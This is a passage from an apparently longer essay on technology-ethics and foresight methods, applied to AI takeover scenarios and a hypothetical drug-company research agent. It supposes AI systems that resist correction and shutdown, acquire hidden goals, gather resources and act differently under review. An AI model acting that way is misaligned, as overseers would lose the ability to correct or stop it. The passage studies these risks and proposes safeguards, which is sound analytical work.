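In 2010, Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding proposed techno-ethical scenarios to address the problem of changing standards. As Brey describes the method, analysts first set out the new technology and the moral beliefs, practices and regulations that surround it. They then work out which controversies it could provoke, using a catalogue of arguments made about earlier technologies, such as that they wouldn't work, would violate rights or would be available only to the rich. Finally, they judge which resolution of each controversy is most plausible. The scenario that Boenink and her colleagues wrote followed medical experiments on humans in the Netherlands from 2010 to 2030 and projected how molecular medicine might change the accepted practice.

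This method accounts for moral change, but Brey objects that it predicts what people will argue about, which may differ from what they ought to argue about. The public may overlook a serious problem because the technology is hard to understand, or argue at length over a misunderstanding. Critics and defenders of AI risk scenarios each accuse the other side of causing one of these mistakes, so predicting the public debate wouldn't settle much of their disagreement.

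Researchers on the ETICA project, which the European Union funded, chose 11 technologies that they expected to develop significantly within 10 to 15 years, including cloud computing, robotics and AI. They searched existing academic, government and company texts for the ethical issues connected with each, then ranked the issues and made recommendations to policymakers. In the table that Bhalla and colleagues reproduce, the concerns about AI include privacy, surveillance and the replacement of people, and those about robotics include privacy, "Overtaking Humankind" and robot rights.

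So a version of the takeover worry is in an official inventory of ethical issues, but that is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. Brey points out that many of ETICA's sources didn't use any method of futures research, and that its researchers mostly collected predictions when they should have examined each one critically. An issue could get onto the list because many people had written about it, even though they might have taken the idea from a film.

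### Anticipatory technology ethics

Brey designed ATE to keep what worked in these methods. He took over ETICA's three levels and defined them more carefully. A technology is a collection of related techniques, such as those for splitting and fusing atomic nuclei. An artifact is something people make with the techniques, such as a reactor, a bomb or a smoke detector. Brey also puts procedures, such as irradiating food, at this level. An application is a particular use of an artifact, or a way of setting it up for that use.

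The levels keep objections apart. Somebody who has no quarrel with in vitro fertilization may still object to using it to make older women pregnant. Brey sorts the issues at each level into three kinds:

| Level | Kind of issue | Brey's example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Inherent in the technology | Genetic engineers manipulate DNA |
| | A consequence of nearly every version | Nuclear power produces waste |
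| | A specific risk of developing it | Nanorobots copy themselves and nobody can stop them ("grey goo") |
| Artifact | Inherent in the artifact | A video game depicts people in a degrading way |
| | A consequence of nearly every use | Petrol cars emit greenhouse gases |
| | A specific risk of using it | Phone companies or others track a smartphone's owner |
| Application | The intended use | Doctors use in vitro fertilization for older women |
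| | Unintended effects on users | Violent games may make some players more aggressive |
| | Unintended effects on other people | A company's toxic emissions harm its neighbours |

Brey warns against assuming that the most general issues matter most. He thinks any objection to nuclear technology as such is probably less important than the specific issues with nuclear weapons and nuclear energy.

Ethicists can't examine an artifact until somebody has described it, so ATE starts with forecasting. For the technology level, Brey thinks engineers can supply everything an ethicist needs. For artifacts and applications, the ethicist should first look for existing forecasts and technology assessments, then survey experts or bring them together, for example in a Delphi panel. The experts should include historians, sociologists and marketing experts as well as engineers. If she still doesn't know enough,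 she has to carry out her own futures study.

Ideally, the ethicist would have a prediction of which artifacts and applications will appear in each area of life, such as healthcare, transport and defence, and when. It would cover how the technology might combine with others, whether the products would be in significant demand, and whether anyone could supply them reliably. Brey admits that most studies will lack the time and money for this.

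He allows ethicists to take ideas from science fiction, as long as someone then checks whether the ideas are feasible and plausible. Under his method, an AI scenario can therefore resemble a novel, but it fails if nobody has checked it. He also expects ethicists to focus especially on applications that could cause harm or injustice. This helps them find problems, but scenarios chosen for their harmfulness can't be used to estimate how common the harm will be.

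**Identification.** The ethicist searches these descriptions for conflicts with moral values. First she turns each value into conditions she can check. For example, Brey defines information privacy as the right to control access to information about oneself, so the ethicist would ask whether people will be able to control access to the information a given system holds about them.

His checklist is much longer than Palm and Hansson's. It has dozens of entries, from bodily harm and freedom of movement to justice between generations, under four headings: harms and risks, rights, distributive justice, and well-being and the common good. He says that any such list will be incomplete, and gives the example that most have no place for the question of whether advanced robots should have rights. He therefore tells ethicists to search the literature as well, and to draw on their own intuitions or the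 moral views of the people affected.

In the evaluation stage, the ethicist then judges how important each issue is, how likely it is to become significant in society, and where values conflict. Three optional stages follow. In design feedback, she helps the engineers change the product. In responsibility assignment, she works out who should deal with which problem. In the governance stage, she makes recommendations to policymakers.

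Brey applies this approach to ambient intelligence, meaning rooms and vehicles with built-in sensors and computers that respond to the people in them. At the technology level, the devices recede into the background, so people may not know that one is recording them. At the artifact level, a device's ability to recognize emotions raises a privacy problem. At the application level, a device might ask its users to consent to its decisions, which does not work if the user is a small child. As design feedback, he suggests that engineers limit the data that the devices store and encrypt it.

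### What TechEthos changed

The European project TechEthos, which ran from 2021 to 2023, used anticipatory technology ethics (ATE) to assess climate engineering, neurotechnologies and digital extended reality, which includes virtual reality. In *From speculation to reality*, Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) report that the original method didn't make foresight central enough, relied mostly on experts, was unclear about how far ahead to look, and concentrated on harm at the expense of benefits.

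They also found the three levels too blurred to apply consistently to such different subjects, so they redefined the levels. In their example, climate engineering is a family of technologies, carbon capture and storage is a technology in that family, and capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air at a particular industrial site is a technique in use.

The revised procedure has six steps. Analysts describe the technology, examine the philosophical ideas behind it, and identify the values at stake. Then they study the stories people tell about it, use those stories in conversations with the people involved, and write questions for its designers. For example, they might ask the designers of a virtual reality system whether it will change users' behaviour and who would profit from the change.

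One of the stories they mention, "Be careful what you wish for", is also the moral of Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. Analysts who followed the fourth step would treat his example as a clue to what people fear and take for granted. This is reasonable, but they would still have to test his two premises by other means. Umbrello and colleagues also report that people's judgements of a technology are clearly connected to their judgements of those who make and promote it. Critics of AI risk make a similar connection when they move from assessing AI companies' claims to judging the characters of the people who run those companies.

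The biggest change concerns probability. Brey wanted ethicists to consider how likely an issue was, but Umbrello and colleagues tell them to compare several plausible futures and discuss which effects different groups would find desirable. They object that calling an issue likely always leaves open who considers it likely and on what evidence.

That is a fair question, but without likelihoods, a regulator with one team of inspectors and ten plausible scenarios has less basis for choosing where to send the team. TechEthos judged a scenario plausible if it kept to its own internal logic across its social, technical, economic and political parts. A carefully written novel can pass this test, which is weaker than plausibility as defined earlier because it does not require positive reasons to think that the events could occur. Umbrello and colleagues name empirical evaluation of the revised method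 as a next step.

### An AI agent that does research

Suppose a drug company is considering using an AI agent that carries out research with little supervision. The agent would read papers, form hypotheses, write software, order experiments from an outside laboratory and report to a supervisor once a week. Early versions are in use elsewhere, but nobody knows how companies will use stronger ones. The company asks an ethicist to assess the agent with ATE.

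She starts with the technology and asks the engineers to describe it. They tell her that the agent learns its behaviour in training instead of following rules somebody wrote, takes many steps without asking permission, and works faster than people can read.

One inherent issue is whether people should delegate scientific judgement at all. An agent might decide, for example, that a result is worth the lives of forty mice. A consequence of nearly every such agent is more work than its supervisors can check, which makes it unclear who should answer for a mistake. ETICA's list for AI includes this as the "responsibility gap". A specific risk is that an agent pursues its task in ways nobody intended and gets around attempts to correct it. Loss of control therefore has a place in ATE, in the same row of the table as grey goo.

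But to assess that risk she needs a forecast of how agents much stronger than today's will behave. Under ATE, she would get this forecast from engineers, but they may not have one, so Brey's confidence in them looks misplaced. Nuclear engineers could work out from physics that a reactor would produce waste. AI engineers can describe what present agents do, but they can't predict from a learning system's design how a far more capable one would act.

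At the artifact level she examines the product the company would install, an agent with an account at the outside laboratory, a budget, a memory of its earlier work and a login to a database of patient records. The login raises a privacy issue before anyone gives the agent a task. Nearly every use will produce fluent reports, which may persuade readers even if the experiments were unsound. There is also a specific risk that the agent will order a substance nobody approved.

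She now has to define accountability in a way she can check. She might define it as a named person's ability to explain why the agent ordered each experiment and to cancel the order before work begins. If the agent can order three hundred experiments overnight and the supervisor sees only a one-page summary on Friday, the product fails this test. She can establish that from the specification, without a forecast. She does need a forecast to say whether companies will keep giving agents so much freedom, because that depends on prices, competitors and what insurers will accept.

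At the application level, the issues depend on who uses the agent and for what. One customer might use it to look for an antibiotic and another to look for a poison. Junior chemists who work with it may never learn to design an experiment themselves, which is an unintended effect on users. Any harm to the patients in the database would fall on people who aren't users and never chose to be involved.

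An AI company could also buy the agent and have it design a better version of itself. The takeover story in the first section begins this way, and in ATE it counts as a use of an artifact. An ethicist could miss this use if she looked only at the general features of AI or only at the drug company's plans. To judge its importance, she would need to know how many companies will try it and how much it will speed them up, which she cannot learn from ATE.

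The lack of forecasts causes the most trouble at the evaluation stage. The privacy problem is almost certain to arise and moderately serious. Loss of control could be far worse, but the experts she consults may disagree enormously about how likely it is. Brey tells her to assess both importance and likelihood but not how to combine them, so she could rank either problem first, depending on which criterion she gives more weight.

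She can still recommend some precautions in the optional stages. As design feedback, she might propose that a person approve every order and that the agent have access to the patient database only when it needs it. The company could name someone responsible for the agent's experiments, and a regulator could require records of everything it orders. These steps are modest enough to take while the forecast is still disputed.

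### Holding a takeover scenario to the same standard

An ethicist reviewing a typical takeover scenario in this way would first ask for a description of the artifact and its application. The scenario usually gives half a sentence to how the system "collects money, computing power and access", and she would want to know which accounts it used, who gave it access and what they hoped to gain. Some writers supply part of this. Carlsmith devotes a whole premise to the incentives for building such systems, and the Sable story describes its AI at length, although a long description of an imaginary product is not evidence that a company will build it.

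She would also ask who gains and who loses. This matters even in a takeover scenario where everyone dies at the end, because most of the events happen before then and the remedies have downsides too. A halt to AI development, for example, could deprive a patient of a lifesaving drug that the research agent would have found. Umbrello and colleagues are right to want benefits included in the assessment, since nobody can judge a proposed ban by looking only at the harms it would prevent.

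Takeover stories often lead to a single demand on governments, whereas the optional stages of ATE produce separate tasks for designers, companies and regulators. eTA also requires repeated review with the developers, while a published scenario stays the same. The makers of the Sable video did part of this work when they brought the AI's abilities closer to those of existing systems.

However, both methods have serious gaps on loss of control. The nearest item on Palm and Hansson's list is "control, influence and power", which an assessor could easily take to mean the power of some people over others. Brey's list includes bodily harm and the right to life, so it covers extinction as an outcome, but it has no entry for people's continued ability to stop or correct what they have built.

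An AI system that pursued a goal nobody had given it would fit badly into Brey's application level. He defines an artifact as something that produces a desired result when people operate it properly, and an application as somebody's use of it for a purpose. All three kinds of issue at the application level concern such uses and their side effects, whereas no user would have chosen this system's goal. Brey does list an uncontrollable technology, grey goo, among the risks, but he doesn't ask how anyone would notice that they were losing control or how much time they would have.

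Both methods also rely on people being able to correct mistakes. Palm and Hansson can use a short horizon because the ethicist will return for the next review, and by then the engineers may have dealt with the heart monitor's beeping. In the takeover scenario, the system behaves well for as long as people can correct it, so it would pass each review, and the failure would come when no further review was possible.

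Ethicists could fill part of this gap with Brey's own technique of turning a value into conditions to check. They might define control over an AI system as people's ability to see what it is doing, interrupt it and undo its effects, even if it behaves differently under review. The drug company's research agent fails the first condition because its supervisor sees only a weekly report, and she can establish that without a forecast about superintelligence.

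## How far ahead may ethical reasoning go?

The ethicist who assessed the drug company's research agent could settle several questions from its specification, but to assess the worst risk she needed a forecast that nobody could give her. If she waited until she could study stronger agents, the company might by then have dismissed the chemists who used to do the work, and it would be much less willing to hear that it should manage without the agent.

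Philosophers of technology call this problem the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it, but they don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, it is hard to change. Brey (2017), in *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, points out that once companies have spent billions on developing a technology and it has become part of society, nobody can easily alter its basic design. Ethicists who step in earlier have to rely on foresight studies, which Brey admits have often been completely wrong, though they tend to do better over one to five years than over thirty.

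The dilemma gives ethicists a reason to start early, but it doesn't settle how far ahead they should look. Palm and Hansson kept to what people already know about a technology. Arguments about superintelligence go much further, and philosophers were already disputing in the 2000s whether ethics should do so.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a well-known case against looking so far ahead. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, was writing about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, which enthusiasts expected to bring immortality and machines that read minds. The mistake he describes has three steps:

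1. Somebody states a reasonable conditional. If people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder.
2. The "if" drops out. People start to discuss the treatment as though it were on its way.
3. The consequence becomes a demand on people now. Anyone who doubts that research can conquer ageing is an accomplice to murder.

Nobody has learned anything about ageing between the first step and the third.

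Nordmann also looks at how writers remove the "if", which some do by extending a trend. Paralysed patients with brain implants could spell out words on a screen at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 a few years later. The draft minutes of one workshop extrapolated this progress to the speed of natural speech. Nordmann objects that steering a device by concentrating is not an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so no trend leads from one to the other.

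Other writers shift the burden of proof. Nordmann's example is Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that it was "at least as unwarranted" to assume that AI is impossible or thousands of years away as to assume the opposite, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann reads this as a leap from uncertainty to equal probability. He compares it to creationists who want equal treatment because biologists can't prove evolution absolutely. That is unfair to Bostrom, since a person can consider a possibility without giving it even odds. But Nordmann is right that "we can't rule it out" is a poor reason for favoring one possibility over all the others we can't rule out.

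He also complains that ethical concern is a scarce resource. Ethicists who debated mind-reading machines paid less attention to deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremors or depression and can also change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. He further objects that questions about radically enhanced people make no sense, because nobody has a standpoint from which to judge beings so different from themselves. That second objection hardly affects takeover scenarios, because people can know they don't want to be killed without imagining being superhuman.

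### When the "if" has gained evidence

Nordmann contrasts these cases with global warming. He says the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the warming trend was real, or at least highly plausible, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. He does not object to the sentence "If current trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades", because it led people to ask whether the trends would continue and whether anyone could stop them, rather than to demand an ethics of life under water.

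He therefore objects to an unexamined "if", and his objection gets weaker as evidence for the "if" comes in. His 2007 list of bad conditionals included the claim that if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, lawmakers will have to adjust criminal codes to hold machines responsible. Companies now use AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so a good part of that "if" has come true. This makes the subject real, but the "then" still needs its own argument, because a court could instead hold the company that built or ran the agent responsible.

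A takeover scenario depends on a series of uncertain conditions. Evidence that AI agents sometimes disobey does not establish that stronger agents would resist all correction, still less that they would end up in charge. Nordmann's objection still applies to anyone who treats takeover as settled on the basis of such evidence. Carlsmith's report largely avoids this mistake by giving each premise its own probability, so readers can see how much doubt remains.

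People warn about climate change and AI takeover to prevent them, which isn't true of Nordmann's immortality example. But climate change required no new capabilities, whereas a takeover requires AI systems far more capable than today's. Warming is also gradual, so people could measure it before acting. The decisive evidence of a takeover might arrive too late to use, which is a reason to investigate early but doesn't make a takeover any more likely.

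Nordmann picks out reasonable extrapolations by looking at which visions of the future "underwrite currently funded research". By this standard, superintelligence became a proper subject for ethics once companies began raising money to build it. The rule is convenient because applying it requires no forecast. However, funding shows what investors hope for, and they can pay for a machine that will never work. The rule also directs attention to what the companies promise, so an ethicist who followed it would have to raise the possible failures herself.

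### Visions as evidence about the present

Nordmann wants ethicists to ask why people should now accept a particular promise about the future, instead of asking what the future will bring. He takes his method, vision assessment, from Armin Grunwald, who heads the German parliament's technology assessment office. The analyst treats a vision as a product of its time and asks how credible it is, whether the technology would solve a problem that people acknowledge, what criticism of the present it implies, and how it would require people to change.

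Grunwald considered the criticism that ethicists of nanotechnology had become "too futuristic", which would make large parts of their work misguided. He preferred to call such work exploratory philosophy, which can be worthwhile even if it gives engineers no practical advice.

Read this way, the typical takeover story is about a company that builds a machine it doesn't understand while the government fails to notice. It suggests that the people who tell it distrust both companies and regulators and think intelligence brings power. A parliament could act on some of this now, for instance by checking whether its regulator employs anyone who could inspect such a machine. But this reading can't show whether a takeover could happen. Villagers may tell stories about a dam because they resent the company that built it, but their resentment doesn't tell us whether the dam is cracked.

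Grunwald thinks assessors need to look ahead as well as do this kind of reading. He gives his current position in a long interview, *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (Grunwald and Frigo, 2026). The five kinds of knowledge he says assessors need include "hermeneutic" knowledge, which comes from interpretation, and "prospective" knowledge of possible consequences. Since "we don't have any data from the future", assessors have to get prospective knowledge partly from models and theories in fields such as economics and engineering.

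He thinks of assessors as "mapmakers of the future" who draw several routes, describe the drawbacks and benefits of each, and leave the choice to politicians and the public. An assessor who only warned of dangers, or only looked for opportunities, would give an incomplete assessment.

Grunwald also acknowledges that the choice of topic can have effects. His office's study of power blackouts made an impact before the office had published any results. This gives some support to Nordmann's worry about attention, because an ethicist influences the debate just by taking up the subject of AI takeover, though declining to take it up influences the debate too.

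### Giving weight to what is at stake

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that arguing about whether a topic is too speculative is a distraction. Ethicists who avoided speculative scenarios would leave scientists without guidance about where their research should lead, and would have to give up some of the most important projects in ethics. She thinks ethicists should work on whatever does the most good, which depends on both what is at stake and what is likely.

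Nordmann's point about scarce attention doesn't by itself justify putting the more likely problem first. Suppose a county engineer has one free week, which is enough time to remove either of two dangers. This year, an old footbridge has a 50% chance of collapsing and killing four people, and a dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting and drowning 20,000. The expected number of deaths is 2 for the bridge and 20 for the dam, so she should start with the dam, even though it will almost certainly hold. Nordmann would also have to show that the less likely problem matters less once its size is taken into account.

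Speculation can be useful even before anyone has estimated a probability. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, argues that it can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise miss. Nordmann partly agrees, saying that philosophers learn from Descartes's evil demon without believing in it. The Oxford Martin School's *Speculating about technology in ethics* sensibly asks ethicists to make clear whether they are doing a thought experiment or discussing something that might happen.

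Roache's principle runs into difficulty at very low probabilities. One of her examples is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Before physicists switched it on in 2008, opponents went to court because they feared it would destroy the earth. Leben recalls in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* that most physicists dismissed this as extremely unlikely, but none said it was impossible. He asks how large such a probability has to be before it should count.

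The principle sets no minimum probability, so a large enough imagined loss outweighs every ordinary problem at any probability above zero. People can therefore gain priority for a scenario by imagining a larger disaster. Estimates of very small probabilities are also unreliable. If a physicist calculates a risk of one in a billion, the chance that she has made a mistake is much higher than that.

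Roache could reply that she wants the best net result, so ethicists must also weigh the downsides of a precaution and the good that the technology might do. That does limit the reasoning somewhat, but it also requires probabilities for the benefits, and nobody has those either. Hopster, who writes about how values may change, thinks that possibilities without a serious chance of coming true are a distraction. He concludes that scenarios must meet some plausibility requirement, but says that few have considered what exactly it should be. Nordmann later wrote a separate paper on plausibility.

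### Arguments from mere possibility

Hansson, who helped to design eTA, offers a way to set limits without probabilities. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, examines what he calls mere possibility arguments, which have this form:

1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. Therefore, nobody should do A.

There is also a positive version, in which B is desirable and people should therefore do A.

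Such arguments are sometimes good enough. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. "It might be loaded" is an adequate reason to stop him, although nobody has evidence that it is. He also loses nothing by putting it down. The possibility that tiny devices for carrying drugs around the body will turn out to be toxic is a less persuasive reason not to develop them, because they might also cure people.

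But anyone can produce these arguments without limit, since almost any action could, for instance, start a quarrel that ends in a war. If people consider only the possibilities someone happens to mention, the loudest or best-funded side will usually win. Hansson proposes two tests to prevent this.

One test of an argument about an action's future effects is whether the action could just as easily have an opposite effect that matters as much. Armies might use insect-sized flying robots to attack people, but they might also use them to gather intelligence, which could help prevent wars. If the two effects are equally plausible and equally important, neither gives a reason to build the robots or to ban them.

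The test of alternative causes is whether something as bad could happen just as easily without the action. Critics warned that nanotechnology would widen the gap between people with and without access to it. Hansson replies that any useful new technology can be expected to create such a gap, so the gap is no special reason to object to nanotechnology.

Science can rule out other possibilities. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, quotes Roache's remarks about the particle accelerator as a mere possibility argument. This is slightly harsh, because she wrote of an extremely slim chance, which is more than a bare possibility. But he answers the fear itself well by pointing out that particles from space with the same or higher energies constantly hit the earth without destroying it. In 1969 some people feared that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, would convert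 all the planet's natural water and kill everything. Scientists soon showed that it did not exist, so there was no need to multiply a tiny probability by the value of the earth.

Hansson also warns that precautions can outlast the reasons for them. In the early 1980s many countries imposed a lifetime ban on blood donations from men who have sex with men, because of HIV. Several kept the ban after better blood tests had made it unnecessary. Biologists handled the first experiments in genetic modification more flexibly. They voluntarily paused some in 1974, agreed at a conference the next year that the dangers were manageable, and resumed work with safeguards. A possibility that nobody has yet investigated may justify such a pause, provided people use the time to investigate it.

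### Testing one sentence about AI

The claim that a future AI might disempower humanity becomes an argument only when someone uses it to support a conclusion about what people should do, for example that AI companies should stop building more capable systems.

A future AI might destroy humanity, but it might also save humanity, perhaps by designing a vaccine in time to stop a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone. As long as neither side explains how its event would come about, nobody can say which is more plausible, so Hansson treats the two possibilities as cancelling each other out.

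The speaker can break the tie by giving a mechanism. She might say that training can produce goals the makers did not intend, and that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. An optimist would then have to explain why the vaccine requires an AI of this kind. Hansson makes a similar point about people who cited cheap desalination as a reason to develop nanotechnology, although nobody knew which technology, if any, would make desalination cheap. The optimist may have a good explanation, but both sides are now discussing mechanisms that others can check.

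The test of alternative causes gives different results for different listeners. An AI can't take over if nobody builds it, so a worldwide halt would prevent a takeover for as long as the halt lasted. A strict reading of Hansson's wording would still let any equally plausible disaster, such as a nuclear war, defeat the argument for a halt. That seems to make the argument too easy to defeat, since a nuclear war is possible whether or not anyone builds the AI. The possibility of war should count against the halt only if the halt would make war more likely.

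The argument is weaker for a single company. If its rivals carry on, an AI takeover may be about as possible as before, and the company can say that stopping would achieve nothing. This reply depends on the factual claim that the rivals would carry on, and each company that continues because of it makes the claim truer for the others.

Hansson also recommends checking whether the same warning applies equally to other technologies. Someone could invent a chain of accidents by which a new battery ruins humanity, but batteries don't pursue goals, so the speaker's mechanism is fairly specific to AI. In a note, Hansson lists signs of a serious case: the danger is new, has no limits in space or time, and interferes with complex systems in balance. A takeover would show at least the first two, but so did polywater, which people feared would spread over the whole planet. These signs indicate how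 bad an event would be if it happened, and an invented scenario can easily have all of them.

The tests also have a weakness. Because Hansson counts possibilities that nobody can tell apart as tied, the less people know, the more warnings cancel out, and one of those warnings could be true. A speaker who has only the bare sentence can still ask for precautions that impose little burden, as with the pistol. She might ask companies to keep a reliable way to shut down their systems. A worldwide halt would be far more burdensome, so she would have to explain how the takeover would come about to justify one.

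## How is a set of scenarios built?

An explanation of how an AI takeover could happen is one scenario. Planners usually want several, because they need a policy that works tolerably well in more than one future. A port authority that plans only for growing trade may build a huge dock that ends up empty. If it also considers a future in which trade shrinks, it might build the dock in stages. It can see the advantage of this without knowing which future is more likely.

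People who write about AI risk more often follow a single path in detail, as the AI 2027 scenario does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a disagreement about this approach. Supporters say that a detailed path forces critics to name the step they find implausible. Sceptics reply that a series of plausible steps can still be implausible as a whole, and Yudkowsky and Soares's website gives readers of the Sable story the same warning. Both have a point. If a story has ten steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before, critics may struggle to fault any of them, but the story has only about a 35% chance of happening as written. Every scenario in a set has the same weakness, but readers of a set are less likely to assume that any one scenario will happen.

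### Morphological analysis

Planners can build a set of scenarios using morphological analysis. They choose the factors that matter most, list the states each factor could be in, rule out pairs of states that can't occur together, and pick a few very different combinations from the rest. This helps them find futures beyond the good one, the bad one and the one in between that they would probably produce if they wrote down whatever came to mind.

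For AI, they might start with these factors:

| Factor | Possible states in 2035 |
|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | Stalls; continues; accelerates |
| Leading developers | One; a few; dozens |
| Oversight | Voluntary promises; national laws; a binding treaty between the major powers |
| Relations between the major powers | Cooperation; rivalry; war |
| Freedom given to AI systems | Only advise; act with approval; act without approval |

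Five factors with three states each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations. Suppose the planners decide that the major powers couldn't keep a binding treaty while at war with each other. The other three factors can combine in 27 ways, so ruling out this pair leaves 216 combinations. The planners might also decide that progress can't accelerate if AI systems only advise, because they expect acceleration to come from AI systems that do research by themselves. That pair also covers 27 combinations, but three of those were already removed, so 192 remain.

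Checking pairs takes much less work than checking every full combination. The table contains only 90 pairs of states from different factors. With ten factors, there would be 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs. But three states can be impossible together even when any two of them are compatible, so planners sometimes have to check triplets as well.

They can also score pairs instead of simply accepting or rejecting them. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of future technology that distant observers might detect, rated each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). It rejected every pair that scored below 2, which left three scenarios for the global factors. A language model generated arguments about the pairs, but people made the final judgements. A lower cut-off could have left more scenarios.

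Planners still have to choose a handful of the 192 remaining combinations, and they can't do this by arithmetic. Two combinations that differ only in the number of developers may require the same policies, so writing a scenario for each adds little. A typical takeover scenario could start from accelerating progress, one leading developer, voluntary promises, rivalry between the powers and AI systems that act without approval. In a useful second scenario, progress might stall while dozens of companies sell AI systems under national laws.

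### Checking traceability and consistency

Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, proposes two criteria for judging the result. Scenarios are traceable if a reader can follow how their makers arrived at them. To check this, the reader looks for answers to four questions in the published account:

1. Which future developments did the makers consider?
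2. How did they think these developments affect one another?
3. Why does each scenario combine the developments it does?
4. Why did they choose these scenarios, and this many?

Consistency means the absence of contradictions, and Kosow looks for it at four levels. Within one scenario, the reader can list the state of every factor and compare the states pair by pair. Across the set, she can check that the scenarios share assumptions about cause and effect. If regulation slows research in one scenario and speeds it up in another, somebody should explain why. She can also check the text of a scenario against any numbers that go with it. Finally, she can compare the makers' understanding of how the world works with the computer model that produced the numbers.

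Kosow tried the criteria on two environmental projects, one for Germany's environment agency and one about Lima's water supply. In both, experts had judged how strongly each development would promote or hinder the others, and an algorithm then found the combinations that fitted those judgements. On a scale of 1 to 6, Kosow gave the scenarios 6 and 5 for internal consistency. But outsiders and people unfamiliar with the method found it hard to trace the assumed connections between developments, so Kosow rated traceability 2 for them and 6 for insiders who knew the method. These are one researcher's ratings of two cases, but they suggest that a careful method can produce consistent scenarios whose logic most readers can't follow.

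Even a perfect score for consistency would not make a scenario plausible, because Kosow treats consistency as necessary for plausibility but not sufficient.

### Three recent sets for AI

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present five scenarios in *Advanced AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They began with 25 factors that could change major decisions and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. They turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI systems can make AI research at least three times faster, whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, or whether a binding international agreement restricts the most powerful models.

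Nine such questions give 512 combinations. The team removed pairs and triplets that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and the four exclusions it lists would leave 210. Most of the narrowing therefore came when the team used its own judgement to group the remaining combinations into about ten storylines. These became five scenarios with two endings each, including one called "Loss of Control".

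The Centre for Future Generations explains its choices in enough detail for readers to find mistakes. It says it left out futures in which people can freely download powerful models without large-scale misuse. But the pair it lists for this exclusion combines such models with inadequate guardrails, which it defines as the case where misuse can happen. This is probably a slip, but readers could not have spotted it without the Centre's explanation.

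Twenty experts commented on the drafts. The team excluded people with direct industry ties, but several of those it invited came from organisations that study AI risk, including two from the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but after hearing the experts it added an ending in which the rivalry continues without such conflict. It assigned no probabilities to the scenarios, and it acknowledges that some perspectives may still be missing and that events were moving faster than its reviews.

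The UK Government Office for Science used a similar method for its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. In 2023, officials took five factors with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. They cut these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts contributed to the report.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates that set. It uses six factors, each scored from 1 to 5: capability, access to models, security, adoption, displacement of workers and global cooperation. Progress slows in two of the new scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one. In that one, "Take-Off", AI systems have acquired hidden goals during training, resist control and run critical systems. Something close to a takeover scenario is therefore now part of official British planning, alongside four futures that require different preparations.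 The officials did not estimate likelihoods, so its inclusion does not show how likely it is. They also left out any response by the UK government, so that departments could test their own policies against each scenario.

The Government Office for Science admits that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used. They therefore leave out a future in which AI is highly capable but the law, high prices or public distrust keep most people from using it, although the office says this could happen. Kosow looks for inconsistencies between two forms of the same scenario, and the report has a small one. The security heading in "Slow Burn" gives a score of 4, while the description of the chart gives about 5.

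Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) built a set of scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress has stalled, slowed, continued or accelerated by 2030. The team combined published research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends, and scored the AI systems in each scenario on nine abilities, including language, creativity and handling physical objects. For each scenario, they also give a historical parallel and reasons for and against it. The parallel for a stall is passenger aircraft, whose speed rose sharply between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

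A single axis is easy to understand, but using one assumes that AI abilities keep improving at roughly their present relative rates. Hobbs and colleagues therefore add two variants to each scenario, such as "Forgetful AI", which reasons well but struggles to learn anything new once it is in use. The scenarios mainly describe what AI systems can do, so a government worried about who would control those systems would need to add other factors.

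The OECD set uses evidence up to October 2025. In its stalled scenario, AI systems in 2030 succeed about half the time at software tasks that would take an expert four hours. For February 2026, the month the OECD published its scenarios, the Government Office for Science cites a figure of 12 hours from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario describes.

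### Role-play and the Futures Wheel

A team that writes scenarios can easily make every character as sensible as the team itself. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, recommends role-play as another approach. Participants take opposing roles and see which strategies and unplanned chances to cooperate emerge. His survey of methods led to Intelligence Rising, a role-play exercise about the future of AI.

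Suppose one player runs an AI company, another runs its rival and a third is a minister. The first finds a fault and delays her product, the second launches at once, and the minister hears about both decisions from a journalist. The players have found a gap in the rules, which didn't require anyone to tell the minister. But the game doesn't show how often real companies would behave like this, because the players had no money at stake.

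In a role-play of an AI takeover, whoever plays the AI or decides its abilities has to rely on existing beliefs about it. Role-play is therefore more useful for examining what people do in such a scenario than what the AI does. Avin adds that these exercises take considerable resources and expertise to run well.

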